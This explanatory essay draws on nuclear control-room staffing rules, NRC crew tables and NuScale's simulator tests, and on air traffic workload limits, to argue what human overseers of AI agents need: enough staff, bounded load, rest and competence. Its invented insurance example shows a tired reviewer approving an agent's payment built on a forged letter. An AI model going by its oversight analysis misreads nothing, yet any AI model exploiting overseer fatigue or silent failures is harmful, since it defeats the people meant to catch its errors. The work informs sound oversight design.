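# Staffing, rest and training rules for control rooms, and what they imply for people who oversee AI

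## Why control room rules are compared with human oversight of AI

Nuclear power plants, air traffic control centres and airlines depend on people to supervise dangerous systems, and regulators set rules for how many of them must be on duty, how much work each person may handle, how long anyone may work before resting, and how often staff must prove that they can still do the job. In the nuclear industry, many of these rules followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. According to a National Academies review, investigators traced the operators' errors partly to poor training and a badly designed control room.

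A similar job now exists around artificial intelligence. Organisations hand work to AI systems and assign a person to check the results. Some laws require this kind of oversight, including the European Union's AI Act, which applies the requirement to systems it classes as high-risk. So far, the law has been clearer about requiring oversight than about what it involves. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework paper that grew out of an expert seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that proposals for human oversight typically leave its content unspecified. They also point out that researchers in aviation and nuclear power have spent decades on some of the same questions, which is why control room rules are compared with human oversight of AI.

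### Watching a system that mostly works

The classic description of the job is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge observed that automating an industrial process leaves the operator to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, to call a more experienced operator or take over. Taking over is hard because the process is usually already going wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment. Yet months of watching give the operator no practice, and a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one without anybody noticing. Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible".

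An emergency at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how difficult control room work can become. At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, one of the plant's two main feedwater pumps stopped. These pumps supply the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later interviewed the crew and reconstructed the next half hour almost minute by minute. One operator ran to his console to speed up the other pump while a colleague opened a valve to hold the pressure down. That wasn't enough, but the automation was still working as it should, and the safety system shut the reactor down 29 seconds after the pump failed, according to the timings in another NRC record.

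Then the main steam valves closed unexpectedly, which cut off steam to the remaining pump. A reactor keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and steam generators of this design can boil dry in as little as five minutes. One operator saw that the emergency feedwater system was about to start automatically and decided to start it by hand first, as he had been trained to do. He had to pick the correct pair of buttons from five identical pairs, knee-high on a back panel, while alarms sounded and colleagues talked loudly. He pressed the top pair instead of the fourth, which signaled that both steam generators were leaking. The system then cut off emergency water to both, as it was designed to do.

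The shift supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later. The NRC team concluded that it would have had no significant consequences if the equipment had worked. But both emergency pumps had tripped and two valves failed to reopen, and nobody could fix these problems from the control room. Equipment operators ran to a locked pump room three levels down. The first two to arrive had never done the task before, and they made no progress until a more experienced colleague arrived with a valve wrench. Meanwhile, the assistant shift supervisor lined up a standby pump in about four minutes, a job that had taken other operators 15 to 20 minutes in walkthroughs. The shift technical advisor, whose role was to give the crew independent technical advice, was on a 24-hour shift and asleep half a mile from the plant when he was called. He arrived about a quarter of an hour after the shutdown. The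 steam generators had no source of water for nearly 12 minutes, and the event was over by 2 a.m.

In an invented example, an insurance company settles small claims with thirty AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They read the documents, write to the customer and issue the payment. When an agent's next step exceeds its permissions, the software holds the action and queues it for a human reviewer. A held action is called an escalation. The reviewer reads the agent's summary, clicks "approve" and opens the next one. She has approved two hundred since the morning, nearly all of them rightly. The next payment would go to a bank account whose number an agent copied from a forged letter, but on her screen it looks like the others.

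The two jobs are alike in that each person acts rarely compared with the system, and the employer counts on that person when the system fails. But the reviewer has less help and less warning. Davis-Besse had ten people on shift that night, counting the sleeping advisor, and the reactor's trouble came with the roar of safety valves. The reviewer works alone, and the failure she has to catch is silent. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and a plausible summary of a fraudulent claim is far from an obvious failure.

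Monitoring a reactor is closer to reviewing an approval queue than some readers will expect. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, a study based on observations and interviews of operators at two Canadian plants, found that the difficulty lay more in picking out the findings that mattered from a noisy background than in spotting a faint signal against a quiet one. Some readers will object that operators watch still dials while a reviewer's queue never stops. Researchers once assumed much the same about reactors, and in a Krasnow Institute talk, members of the study's team described placid watching as the common assumption about normal operations.

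There is less direct evidence about people who oversee AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, a set of workshops with psychologists and computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check whether an AI had correctly graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and aimed at designing better interfaces, so they give no error rate, but they do show how easily an ordinary checking task can take longer than the time allowed.

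### Human oversight and the overseer

An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an AI or other automated system and to intervene when it goes wrong. Someone who notices a mistake while using an AI tool is not an overseer in this sense, because nobody assigned them to monitor it.

Gaube and colleagues offer a working definition of human oversight as "deliberate" work by people to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Technology may support them, and the work is often spread over several people. For example, a radiologist may correct single reports while a safety officer watches for a slow decline in the system's accuracy. Gaube and colleagues use "deliberate" to mean that an organisation has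 to designate its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. They judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

The definition excludes arrangements in which a person signs off on outputs only so that there is a signature. Gaube and colleagues regard such arrangements as the most serious danger in badly designed oversight, because the person is responsible for preventing harm without having the power to prevent it, and everyone else believes that a human is in control.

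What would an overseer need in order to have that power? Faas and colleagues borrow an answer from Sterz and co-authors, who list four conditions:

- causal power, the means to change what the system does;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it;
- self-control, being in charge of one's own actions, which fatigue or drink can take away;
- fitting intentions, the motivation to do the job properly.

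### Workload, fatigue and competence

Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's time and attention. Researchers measure it by timing the task, checking whether performance declines, or asking the person. The best-known way of asking is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. They treated workload as the burden on a human operator of reaching a particular level of performance. On that view, workload depends on the person as well as the task, so two reviewers with identical queues can have different workloads.

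According to NASA's manual, the rater scores a task on six scales, each of which converts to a number from 0 to 100. The rater then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the load. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the weighted average:

workload = (sum of rating × weight) ÷ 15

Here is how that might come out for the insurance reviewer, with made-up ratings.

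| Scale | What the rater judges | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | How much bodily activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace created | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | How well the rater thinks the task went (a high number means poorly) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
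| Effort | How hard the rater had to work to do that well | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the rater felt | 60 | 1 | 60 |

The products add up to 1,120, which gives a score of about 75. A plain average of the six ratings would give 58. The weighted score is higher because this reviewer's load comes mostly from time pressure, and the low physical demand of a desk job shouldn't lower the score.

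The questionnaire is cheap and widely used by researchers, but it records opinions. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), a study of how researchers use the questionnaire, notes that task load is a highly subjective measure, and NASA's instructions tell raters that no effective "rulers" for workload exist. The questionnaire also doesn't define a score above which a job is unsafe, so a regulator who wants to cap workload has to get the limit from another source.

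Fatigue is different from workload. *Fatigue management*, guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, uses the definition from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, which is a physiological state of reduced mental or physical capability that can impair alertness and the ability to do safety duties. Its causes are lost sleep, long wakefulness, the body clock and workload. The US rules for nuclear plants define fatigue more narrowly, as the decline in a person's thinking and movement that results from inadequate rest (*§ 26.5 Definitions* in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations). They also separate acute fatigue, which has causes within the past 24 hours, from cumulative fatigue, which builds up over several days of too little rest.

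According to ICAO, a heavy workload can cause fatigue, but either can easily occur without the other. An earlier version of NASA's questionnaire included a fatigue scale, which the researchers dropped because it turned out to be irrelevant to workload. A reviewer can be well rested and still get more escalations than they can handle, or be exhausted with an empty queue. A limit on workload therefore can't replace a limit on fatigue, or the reverse.

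Competence means having the knowledge, skills and attitudes that a job requires. The wording follows the National Research Council's *Human Factors Research and Nuclear Safety* (1988), which asked that the people in a plant be sufficient in number and have what they need to perform effectively. Overseers need competence even when the machine does the skilled work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats Bainbridge's point that monitors without the skill would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over. Competence also fades, and Bainbridge thought that the most reliable automated systems, where people hardly ever step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

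### Four guarantees, and whom they protect

A guarantee, as the term applies to oversight, is a condition of work that the employer must secure before the system may run. Control room rules contain four:

- enough people on duty;
- a bounded load for each of them;
- rest;
- competence, kept up over time.

Davis-Besse involved all of them. The plant had four equipment operators on hand to send out, the man at the back panel was choosing buttons amid alarms, the advisor was asleep during a 24-hour shift, and two of the people at the pumps were learning the task as they did it.

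The rules may be less effective than they look on paper. In 1988 the National Research Council found almost no research measuring whether the regulation of nuclear staffing and training was effective. The four guarantees are also not enough on their own. Of the conditions that Sterz and co-authors list, they cover knowledge and self-control fairly well but do little to ensure causal power, so an overseer can be rested, trained and unhurried and still lack the authority to stop the system. Gaube and colleagues also warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible at all for systems made of many interacting AI agents, in which case no amount of staffing would make it work.

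Still, the guarantees raise the question of whether a company that makes a person the safeguard on an AI system owes that person the conditions anyone would need to do the job. The philosophical maxim "ought implies can" means that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. Bainbridge made a similar point in engineering when she wrote that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment isn't good enough, the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

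Some rules on working conditions protect the worker and others protect the public through the worker, though the two kinds can look identical on paper. A cap on hours might exist because long shifts harm the people who work them, or because a tired operator endangers the town downwind. The US Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of Congress, used reactor operators as its case study of an occupation where shift work can have bad effects on both workers and the public. The division of work between agencies showed that hours at nuclear plants were treated as a matter of public safety. Under a 1988 agreement, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers, investigated injuries at the plants, while the NRC, which regulates reactors, was responsible for working hours.

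The details of the rules also reflect their purpose. Under the federal rule that FindLaw's *Self-declarations* reproduces, a nuclear worker who reports being too tired must have a break of at least 10 hours before returning to the safety duties the rule covers. In the meantime, the employer may assign the worker other duties if a fatigue assessment shows the worker can do them safely. This suggests that the rule isn't purely for the worker's sake, since such a rule would more likely send the worker home.

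Who can waive a rule also depends on whom it protects. An insurance reviewer who wants overtime might reasonably waive a limit on her hours that exists for her own benefit, but she can't waive one that protects the customers whose claims she checks. Rules that protect the public can bind workers as well as employers, and aviation explicitly divides the duty between them. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, employers must set schedules that let people work safely, and staff must use their time off to sleep, arrive fit for duty and report fatigue hazards.

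## Minimum crews in nuclear control rooms

Before 1979, US regulations required a licensed operator or senior operator to be at the controls of a nuclear reactor while it ran, and a senior operator to be at the plant or on call. They set no other staffing requirements for the control room, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), a manual for the officials who judge crew sizes at new plants. An operator's licence lets a person handle the reactor's controls, and a senior operator's licence also lets them direct other operators.

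On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The crew misread the signs and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. The NRC responded by raising the minimum crew size and adding a new position, the shift technical advisor.

### The 1983 table

The NRC first required the larger crew as a temporary measure. *Interim Criteria for Shift Staffing* (1980), a letter to every plant, required a running reactor to have at least two senior operators, two operators and two auxiliary operators, who work equipment around the plant and need no licence. The NRC wanted a second senior operator because one had to stay in the control room, leaving the shift supervisor free to walk around the site. Dircks (1982) gave the commissioners the same reason in *Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Staffing at Nuclear Power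 Plants*, which asked them to put a permanent rule out for comment.

The NRC published that rule on 11 July 1983, with a deadline of 1 January 1984 for plants to comply. People in the industry know it by its place in the federal code, 10 CFR 50.54(m). It sets these minimum numbers for each shift, which the eCFR still carries:

| Reactors operating | Licence | One unit, one control room | Two units, one control room | Two units, two control rooms | Three units, two control rooms | Three units, three control rooms |
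|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Senior operator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None | Operator | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| One | Senior operator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One | Operator | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Two | Senior operator | – | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two | Operator | – | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Three | Senior operator | – | – | – | 3 | 4 |
| Three | Operator | – | – | – | 5 | 6 |

A reactor counts as operating unless it is in cold shutdown or refueling. The one exception to the numbers is for a site with three units in two control rooms. If the two operating reactors share a room, the minimum is two senior operators and four operators.

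The numbers look arbitrary, but two sums produce all of them, and the NRC had already put both into words in its 1980 letter:

senior operators = control rooms with a running reactor + 1

operators = units + control rooms with a running reactor

For a site with two reactors, each running from its own control room, the sums give 2 + 1 = 3 senior operators and 2 + 2 = 4 operators, which matches the table. They also match every other cell, including the exception. Each reactor gets a person at its controls, each busy control room gets a relief operator and a senior operator, and the site gets one more senior operator. The NRC's 2005 manual *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791) calls this a "margin of safety" policy, meaning enough people to run the plant safely, plus one in case something happens to one of them.

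Neither sum has a term for workload. A simple reactor and a complicated one get the same crew.

The rule also fixes where people must be. While a reactor is operating, a senior operator must be in the control room, and another licensed person must be at the controls of each unit that has fuel in it. When workers move fuel in or out of the core, a senior operator with no other duties must supervise them directly. The NRC counts even brief absences as lapses. Its *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements*, a notice about lapses in 1994, includes a supervisor at the Hope Creek plant who walked into the office next door for about 18 seconds and left no senior operator in the room. At Shearon Harris, both operators left for about four minutes with the reactor at power, while a senior operator and three unlicensed colleagues watched the plant.

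The table sets no minimum for unlicensed staff, although the 1980 letter did. The rule therefore doesn't count the work of the people who ran to the pump room at Davis-Besse. Separate regulations cover fire brigades and emergency staff, which created a loophole of sorts. According to the NRC's *Issue 175*, a record of its staffing reviews in the 1990s, the NRC warned plants in 1991 that some had given fire and security duties to operations staff who might be needed elsewhere in an emergency.

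### Five crews for one post

The table gives the crew for one shift, and a plant needs several crews to cover every shift. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 40, one post takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people, not counting sick leave, holidays or training. With five people, each one spends 33.6 hours a week in the post, which leaves 6.4 hours a week, or about eight working weeks a year, for everything else. Training takes up a good part of that, since operators have to keep requalifying.

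The NRC uses the same figure in its standard criteria for conventional plants, which call for enough licensed people to fill five shift rotations. A site with one running reactor therefore needs about 20 licensed people to keep four on duty. The NRC tells reviewers of new designs to consider whether the five-rotation criterion suits those designs.

By the same arithmetic, an insurance company that wants one reviewer on its approval queue at every hour of the week needs about five reviewers. If it has hired only two, nobody watches the queue for most of the week.

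### The shift technical advisor

The table has no row for the shift technical advisor, because the NRC created that post separately and in a hurry. Doane (2021), then the agency's executive director for operations, recounts its history in *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design*, a paper for the commissioners. Studies of the accident had concluded that crews needed to get better at recognising and diagnosing abnormal events, so the NRC required every plant to have an advisor on duty by 1 January 1980. Advisors needed a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how their plant behaves in accidents. They reported to the shift supervisor and weren't allowed to handle the controls or command anyone.

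The NRC meant the advisor post to be temporary. In 1980 it wrote that plants might drop the post once supervisors and senior operators were better qualified and control rooms were better designed, but it never defined how much better. In 1985 the commissioners let plants give the job to one of the senior operators already on shift, and said they preferred this arrangement. Four years later they praised the advisors for providing an *independent* engineering view, which is hard to reconcile with giving the job to a member of the crew. Every operating US reactor still had an advisor on shift in 2021.

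Eight years after the crew at Davis-Besse had to wait for its advisor, the NRC found that 20 of the 79 sites with a dedicated advisor only had that person on call. Staff doubted that someone on call could keep up with the state of the plant. Some plants also had the advisor lead the fire brigade or handle communications during an emergency, when the supervisor needs the advice.

### How the NRC judges a different crew

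The 1983 table was designed for the plants that existed then, with at most three units, no more than two units per control room, and large reactors that need people to act quickly when something breaks. Some newer designs rely on gravity and convection to carry heat away, which gives operators more time to respond and call for help. For such a plant, the table could require too many people, or too few if the work is unusual.

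The NRC first addressed this problem in NUREG-1791. A company could ask for an exemption from the table, and reviewers had to decide whether its proposed crew would keep the public about as safe as the crew in the table would. The 2026 guidance reuses this method for Part 53, the NRC's new licensing framework for commercial plants of any technology. Applicants under Part 53 don't need an exemption because they propose their own minimum crew in a staffing plan. Much of the 2026 document consists of instructions to read "staffing plan" wherever the older one has "exemption request".

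The method has eleven steps, which build on one another. After checking that the application is complete, the reviewer looks at the concept of operations, the applicant's account of what the plant is for and what people and automation each do. It covers normal running, emergencies, maintenance and tests. The 2026 version adds refueling and "load following", in which the plant adjusts its output to demand.

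The applicant must next list the operating conditions, which are the situations the crew has to be able to handle, and analyse those that would challenge people the most. A crew that copes with every situation on the list may still be too small for one that the applicant left out, so the reviewer checks the list for completeness. The reviewer then checks whether the applicant has learned from staffing problems at similar plants and has divided the work sensibly between people and machines.

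The task analysis divides the work into specific tasks. For each one, the applicant lists the information, controls and support a person would need, and looks for problems with timing, workload, awareness of what the plant is doing, and conflicts over resources. The minimum crew size starts to become clear at this stage, because one person, however well trained, can't do two tasks that are due in the same minute if neither can wait.

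The applicant then groups the tasks into jobs, each with its own responsibilities, authority and required skills. The reviewer looks for conflicting roles. In the NRC's standard example, a senior operator who is supposed to keep an overview of the plant is also assigned to work the controls, and the overview is likely to suffer. The NRC also describes a hypothetical job that no current plant has, a specialist who troubleshoots the software behind new systems and takes control if they fail. This is about as close as nuclear guidance comes to describing an AI overseer. The applicant would have to define this person's duties and skills before counting them as crew.

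The reviewer then examines the staffing plan, which must give the number of people, the mix of jobs and the shift schedule for each operating condition. The plan must also cover practical matters such as who may stand in for whom, how long it takes someone to arrive from home, and when the plant may temporarily run below its minimum staffing.

Validation is the last step before the decision, and NUREG-1791 calls it the most important. The applicant puts real crews through performance tests to see whether they can do the work the paper analysis assigned them. Reviewers then weigh all the evidence together. If it falls short, they must specify what further analysis or changes the plan needs. They also check that a binding requirement, such as the plant's technical specifications, holds the plant's operator to the minimum crew afterwards.

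### Twelve reactors and three people

NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactors, gave this method its hardest test. Its plant would have up to 12 reactor modules, all run from a single control room. NuScale first proposed a crew of six: a shift manager, a control room supervisor, a shift technical advisor and three operators. After reviewing its first test results, it tried a crew of three, with two senior operators, one operator and no separate advisor. The calculation behind the 1983 table would give two senior operators and 13 operators for 12 running reactors in one room.

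NuScale ran the tests on a control room simulator in Corvallis, Oregon. The fullest short account is *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advises the NRC. For the six-person version, NuScale ran two trained crews through scenarios chosen for their high workload. These included accidents that the plant's design has to withstand, some more severe accidents, upsets in several modules at once, and a large-scale loss of the control room displays. For the three-person version, NuScale wrote different scenarios of the same kinds, and two crews had to get through three of them.

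To pass, a crew had to finish its tasks within set times, keep its workload acceptable and stay aware of what the plant was doing. Trained observers recorded performance, and the measures included NASA's task-load questionnaire and questionnaires about awareness. NASA's questionnaire has no pass mark, so the committee cites a 2020 paper by Øivind Braarud that develops one way to use it to screen for acceptable workload in control room tests.

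Both crews met all the criteria. The NRC's staff confirmed that the simulator closely matched the planned control room and checked that the participants hadn't had access to results from the pilot tests. They also watched video recordings of the trials. Doane reports that in these recordings the second senior operator had enough spare time to help the supervisor. The staff concluded that three people could run the plant safely, and the committee agreed.

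That conclusion depended heavily on the reactor's design. In any accident the plant must be designed to withstand, operators would not need to do anything for the first 72 hours. Even in worse accidents, the analysis found only two human actions that mattered much, both simple. An operator can also, with little effort, shut down a module and leave it to cool passively.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards still cautioned that the computer-driven interface might make operators over-confident, and it wanted training to include confusing partial failures of the interface as well as complete ones. Bainbridge wanted failures to be obvious, and one wrong number on a screen is not obvious in the way a blank screen is. The committee also recommended extra, independent engineering help during the first startup and the climb to full power, until people had experience running several modules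 together. It noted that approving such a crew broke with decades of practice and could set a strong precedent.

### The case for an independent advisor

One committee member, Dennis Bley, attached his own paper on the missing advisor, *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*. He agreed with the committee about NuScale but argued that the agreement should not extend beyond it.

The staff had argued for dropping the post because the computer continuously tracks the plant's critical safety functions, which is a large part of what an advisor does in an emergency. The computer also directs operators to the right procedure, the second senior operator can give advice, and there is time to phone an engineer. Bley thought these arguments dealt well with education and workload but did not address the advisor's independence. A second senior operator belongs to the crew and is likely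 to share its understanding of events, even when that understanding is wrong.

His evidence came partly from his time in the nuclear navy, where he had read many incident reports in which a senior officer who was only watching gave a hint that helped the crew bring the event under control. When such officers took over instead, the response often went badly. He also described a 2010 fire at the H. B. Robinson plant, where seven existing problems affected both the event and the operators' understanding of it. The operators failed to recognise that the reactor was cooling too fast, and said this was because similar events had usually gone differently in simulator training. The training department had also given them wrong information about the effect of resetting a relay.

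Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway ran an experiment comparing three places to put the advisor: at the senior operator's desk, at an adjacent desk with separate displays, or in another room with displays. They saw groupthink, the tendency of a close group to ignore information that doesn't fit its view, in both arrangements inside the control room but not when the advisor sat elsewhere. Crews preferred having the advisor in the control room, where the senior operator often used the advisor as an extra pair of hands.

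NRC staff gave this little weight because nothing bad had come of the groupthink. Bley called that luck and compared it to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers were reassured when seals eroded on earlier flights without failing completely. He's right that a few harmless simulator runs can't show that groupthink is harmless. They also can't show how many accidents an independent advisor would prevent, and Bley himself wrote that event reports don't settle the question.

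He accepted the NuScale crew because its operators learn to shut down a module that becomes confusing, leave it to cool and attend to the others. This removes the distraction that makes an outside view most valuable. At plants without that option, he wanted to keep someone who watches without taking part.

### Part 53 and its two kinds of plant

Part 53 puts the lesson of NuScale into law by treating plants differently according to whether their safety depends on the people who run them. The staffing requirements are in the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*.

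The code calls a plant an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" if people have to act to limit an accident. The applicant must explain why its proposed numbers, positions and qualifications of operators and senior operators are enough to maintain the plant's safety functions in every mode of operation, and must support the explanation with human factors analyses and assessments. The method from NUREG-1791 applies here. Senior operators must supervise the operators, as they do at older plants.

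A plant that doesn't need people in this way is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". Its staff are "generally licensed reactor operators", who work under a general licence instead of an individual one. The applicant has to show that there are enough of them to monitor the fueled reactors continually and that someone is responsible for the plant at all times, but it doesn't have to prove that a particular number can cope with an accident. The design must let these operators receive plant data, send out maintenance staff promptly and carry out their part of the emergency plan.

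Some duties apply to both kinds of plant:

- Operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are stationed.
- The plan must cover support work such as maintenance, security and the fire brigade, which the 1983 table ignores.
- The crew must have access to engineering expertise in all plant conditions, from someone who knows the plant and has a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence.

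The expertise requirement replaces the shift technical advisor and is much looser. The expert may work off site, or serve several plants of similar design if a workload analysis supports it. The NRC has previously accepted a response time of up to ten minutes. An expert who is not on the crew may only advise, which keeps them out of the chain of command. If the Halden result holds up, an off-site expert might even be more independent than one in the control room. But a senior operator on the crew may also fill the role, which removes that independence.

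The NRC approves the staffing plan along with the plant's operating licence, and the company must keep the crew described in the plan until the plant has permanently shut down and removed its fuel, according to the eCFR. The law therefore requires someone to watch the reactor and be able to shut it down, even at a plant where nobody needs to act in an accident.

Employers could sort AI systems in much the same way, by asking what happens if the overseer does nothing for an hour. If an agent holds a large payment until someone approves it, an hour's inaction delays the payment. If the payment goes out unless someone stops it, safety depends on the overseer, and the employer should have to show that it has enough overseers.

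### How firm the numbers are

The evidence for any particular crew size is weak. The NRC traces the 1983 numbers to several studies and investigations by its own staff, the industry and others. But two short sums reproduce the whole table, which suggests that the NRC filled positions and added a spare, and didn't measure how many people an emergency takes. That's a sensible rule of thumb, and a crew of two senior operators and two operators is surely safer than the single person at the controls that the law accepted before 1979, but this doesn't show that a crew needs four people rather than three.

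The NRC reexamined the question in the 1990s, after several events in which crews had been stretched. An industry survey reached 110 of 113 licence holders, and all of them said their staffing was adequate. The agency's own survey found that operators at some plants worried about handling complex events with the people they had. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the operators had less reason than the licence holders to say that staffing was adequate.

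Researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory then studied seven plants in person and took crews through accident scenarios. According to the NRC's summary, plants had no systematic process for deciding how many people they needed, although methods existed. The number of people that plants required varied widely, and plants with reactors from the same manufacturer made very different decisions in the same kind of accident. All seven had adopted the legal minimum as their formal requirement but normally had more people on shift, so their ordinary operation is little evidence of how well the minimum works. The researchers noted that the companies running the plants were trying to cut costs, which could bring staffing closer to the minimum. In 1996 the NRC closed the matter without any new requirements, because it didn't think the evidence could support a general rule.

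NuScale's test is better evidence because it put the proposed crew under pressure, and the crew could have failed. But the test was small. If each of the two crews ran all three scenarios, there were six runs without a failure. A crew that failed 39 percent of such runs would still get through six in a row about one time in twenty, so the runs alone can't rule out failure rates below that. NuScale also tried the three-person crew on the scenarios from its earlier six-person test, but those runs probably don't change this estimate much. All the runs were on a simulator of a plant that nobody had built.

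More runs would narrow that range, but only for the kinds of event that the scenario writers thought to include. The operators at Robinson had also trained on a simulator, and part of their trouble was that the real event looked like one they had practised.

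## Limits on how much traffic a controller handles

NuScale's operators could shut down a confusing reactor module and leave it to cool while they dealt with the others. An air traffic controller can't set an aircraft aside like that, because it needs attention until it lands or enters another controller's airspace. Air traffic control therefore limits traffic before it reaches the controller.

Air traffic limits are set for each sector, a block of airspace assigned to one controller or a small team, who are responsible for the safety of the flights inside it. *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003), written for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, defines a sector's hourly capacity as the largest number of flights that can enter it in an hour without pushing its controllers past a set amount of work. This calculation starts from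 workload, which the 1983 table for reactor crews did not include. Each air traffic service declares a capacity for its sectors, and Europe's central flow managers use it to protect them from overload.

### The alert value in American sectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, gives each sector a "monitor alert parameter", the number of aircraft in the sector at one time that triggers a warning to the area's traffic managers. Under the current rule, the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, the warning means that the sector's efficiency may suffer. It doesn't require anyone to turn aircraft away.

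Until early 2019, the number of aircraft set for each sector came from a table, using a method that dated from 1995. Staff calculated the average time flights spent in the sector on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., then looked up the value. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) gives 5 aircraft for a three-minute crossing, 10 for six minutes and 15 for nine. It doesn't explain these values, but every one up to eleven minutes equals the crossing time divided by 36 seconds, rounded to a whole number. The table fits an assumption that each flight takes about 36 seconds of a controller's work. On that assumption, ten flights in a sector that takes six minutes to cross would fill all 360 seconds of the controller's time.

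The value stayed at 18 for longer crossings. The same division would allow 30 aircraft for an 18-minute crossing, but the warning came at 18, when the controller would be busy only 60 percent of the time. A plausible reason is that a person can keep track of only a limited number of aircraft, even if each needs little work.

The table gave two sectors the same value whenever flights took equally long to cross them, even if aircraft cruised in parallel in one and climbed and descended through each other's paths in the other. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) lists this among the reasons for dropping the table, along with its failure to cover sectors often combined under one controller. The FAA replaced it with a workload model it developed with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor. Local staff can change a sector's baseline value only if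 the traffic managers and representatives of the sector's own area agree, and they must record why. They can also adjust the value for a few hours, for instance when thunderstorms or a broken navigation aid make the work harder.

Traffic managers must look at least an hour ahead, and the FAA recommends looking 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead. For a red alert, the more serious of two levels, they must analyse the forecast, warn the controllers' area, recommend a response and log it. If the same sector sets off alerts at the same time every day, they must look for a lasting remedy, which may mean redrawing the sector.

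### The European limit on busy time

EUROCONTROL's CAPAN method, described in Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, directly estimates how busy a controller is. Analysts run a day's traffic through a computer simulation of the sector. Each event, such as a pilot's first call or a possible conflict between two flights, adds tasks of fixed length to a controller's list. The tasks cover handling flight data, searching for conflicts, coordinating with neighbouring sectors, talking on the radio and working with the radar. Analysts add up the task times for each hour, and EUROCONTROL counts 42 minutes or more of work (70 percent of the hour) as overload.

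The other 30 percent isn't spare time. It covers work that the simulation can't tie to any event, such as a general watch on the radar screen, as well as time to recover. In its simplest form, the method comes down to one formula:

capacity in flights per hour = (0.70 × 3,600 seconds) ÷ seconds of work per flight

Suppose each flight in a sector takes 8 seconds of flight data work, 16 of conflict search, 10 of coordination, 24 of radio and 12 of radar work. The total is 70 seconds per flight, so the sector's capacity is 2,520 ÷ 70 = 36 flights an hour.

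EUROCONTROL set the 70 percent figure by calibrated judgment. It adjusted the simulation during the first CAPAN studies and compared it with exercises in which controllers handled simulated traffic in real time. At least two working controllers from each unit also help check the tasks and their lengths. The threshold is better founded than the nuclear crew numbers because controllers were involved in setting it, but it isn't based on accident rates, and nobody has shown that 70 percent is safe and 75 percent isn't.

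### When the forecast exceeds the limit

Suppose 44 flights are due to enter the invented sector in the next hour. They would bring 51 minutes of work, or 86 percent of the hour. The cheapest response is to add a second controller, who takes over the flight data and the coordination while the first keeps talking to the pilots. Each flight then takes the first controller 52 seconds, and 44 flights keep that person busy for 38 minutes. Capacity rises only to 48 flights, rather than doubling, because one person still does all the radio work.

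If 60 flights are coming, two people aren't enough, and the supervisor can split the sector and put a pair of controllers in each half. Splitting adds work, because a flight that crosses both halves makes a first and last call in each, and each pair has to check it for conflicts. If the radio controller in each half then spends 40 seconds per flight, 60 flights keep each of them busy for 40 minutes, just under the threshold. The sector now needs four people, and the radio controllers' total work per flight has risen from 52 seconds to 80.

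When no controller is available to open another position, traffic managers limit traffic to what the staff can handle by delaying flights on the ground, holding them in the air or sending them around the sector. With one controller in the sector, 36 flights enter and the other eight wait or take another route. An insurance company that followed the same principle would pause some of its AI agents when its reviewers couldn't keep up with the approval queue.

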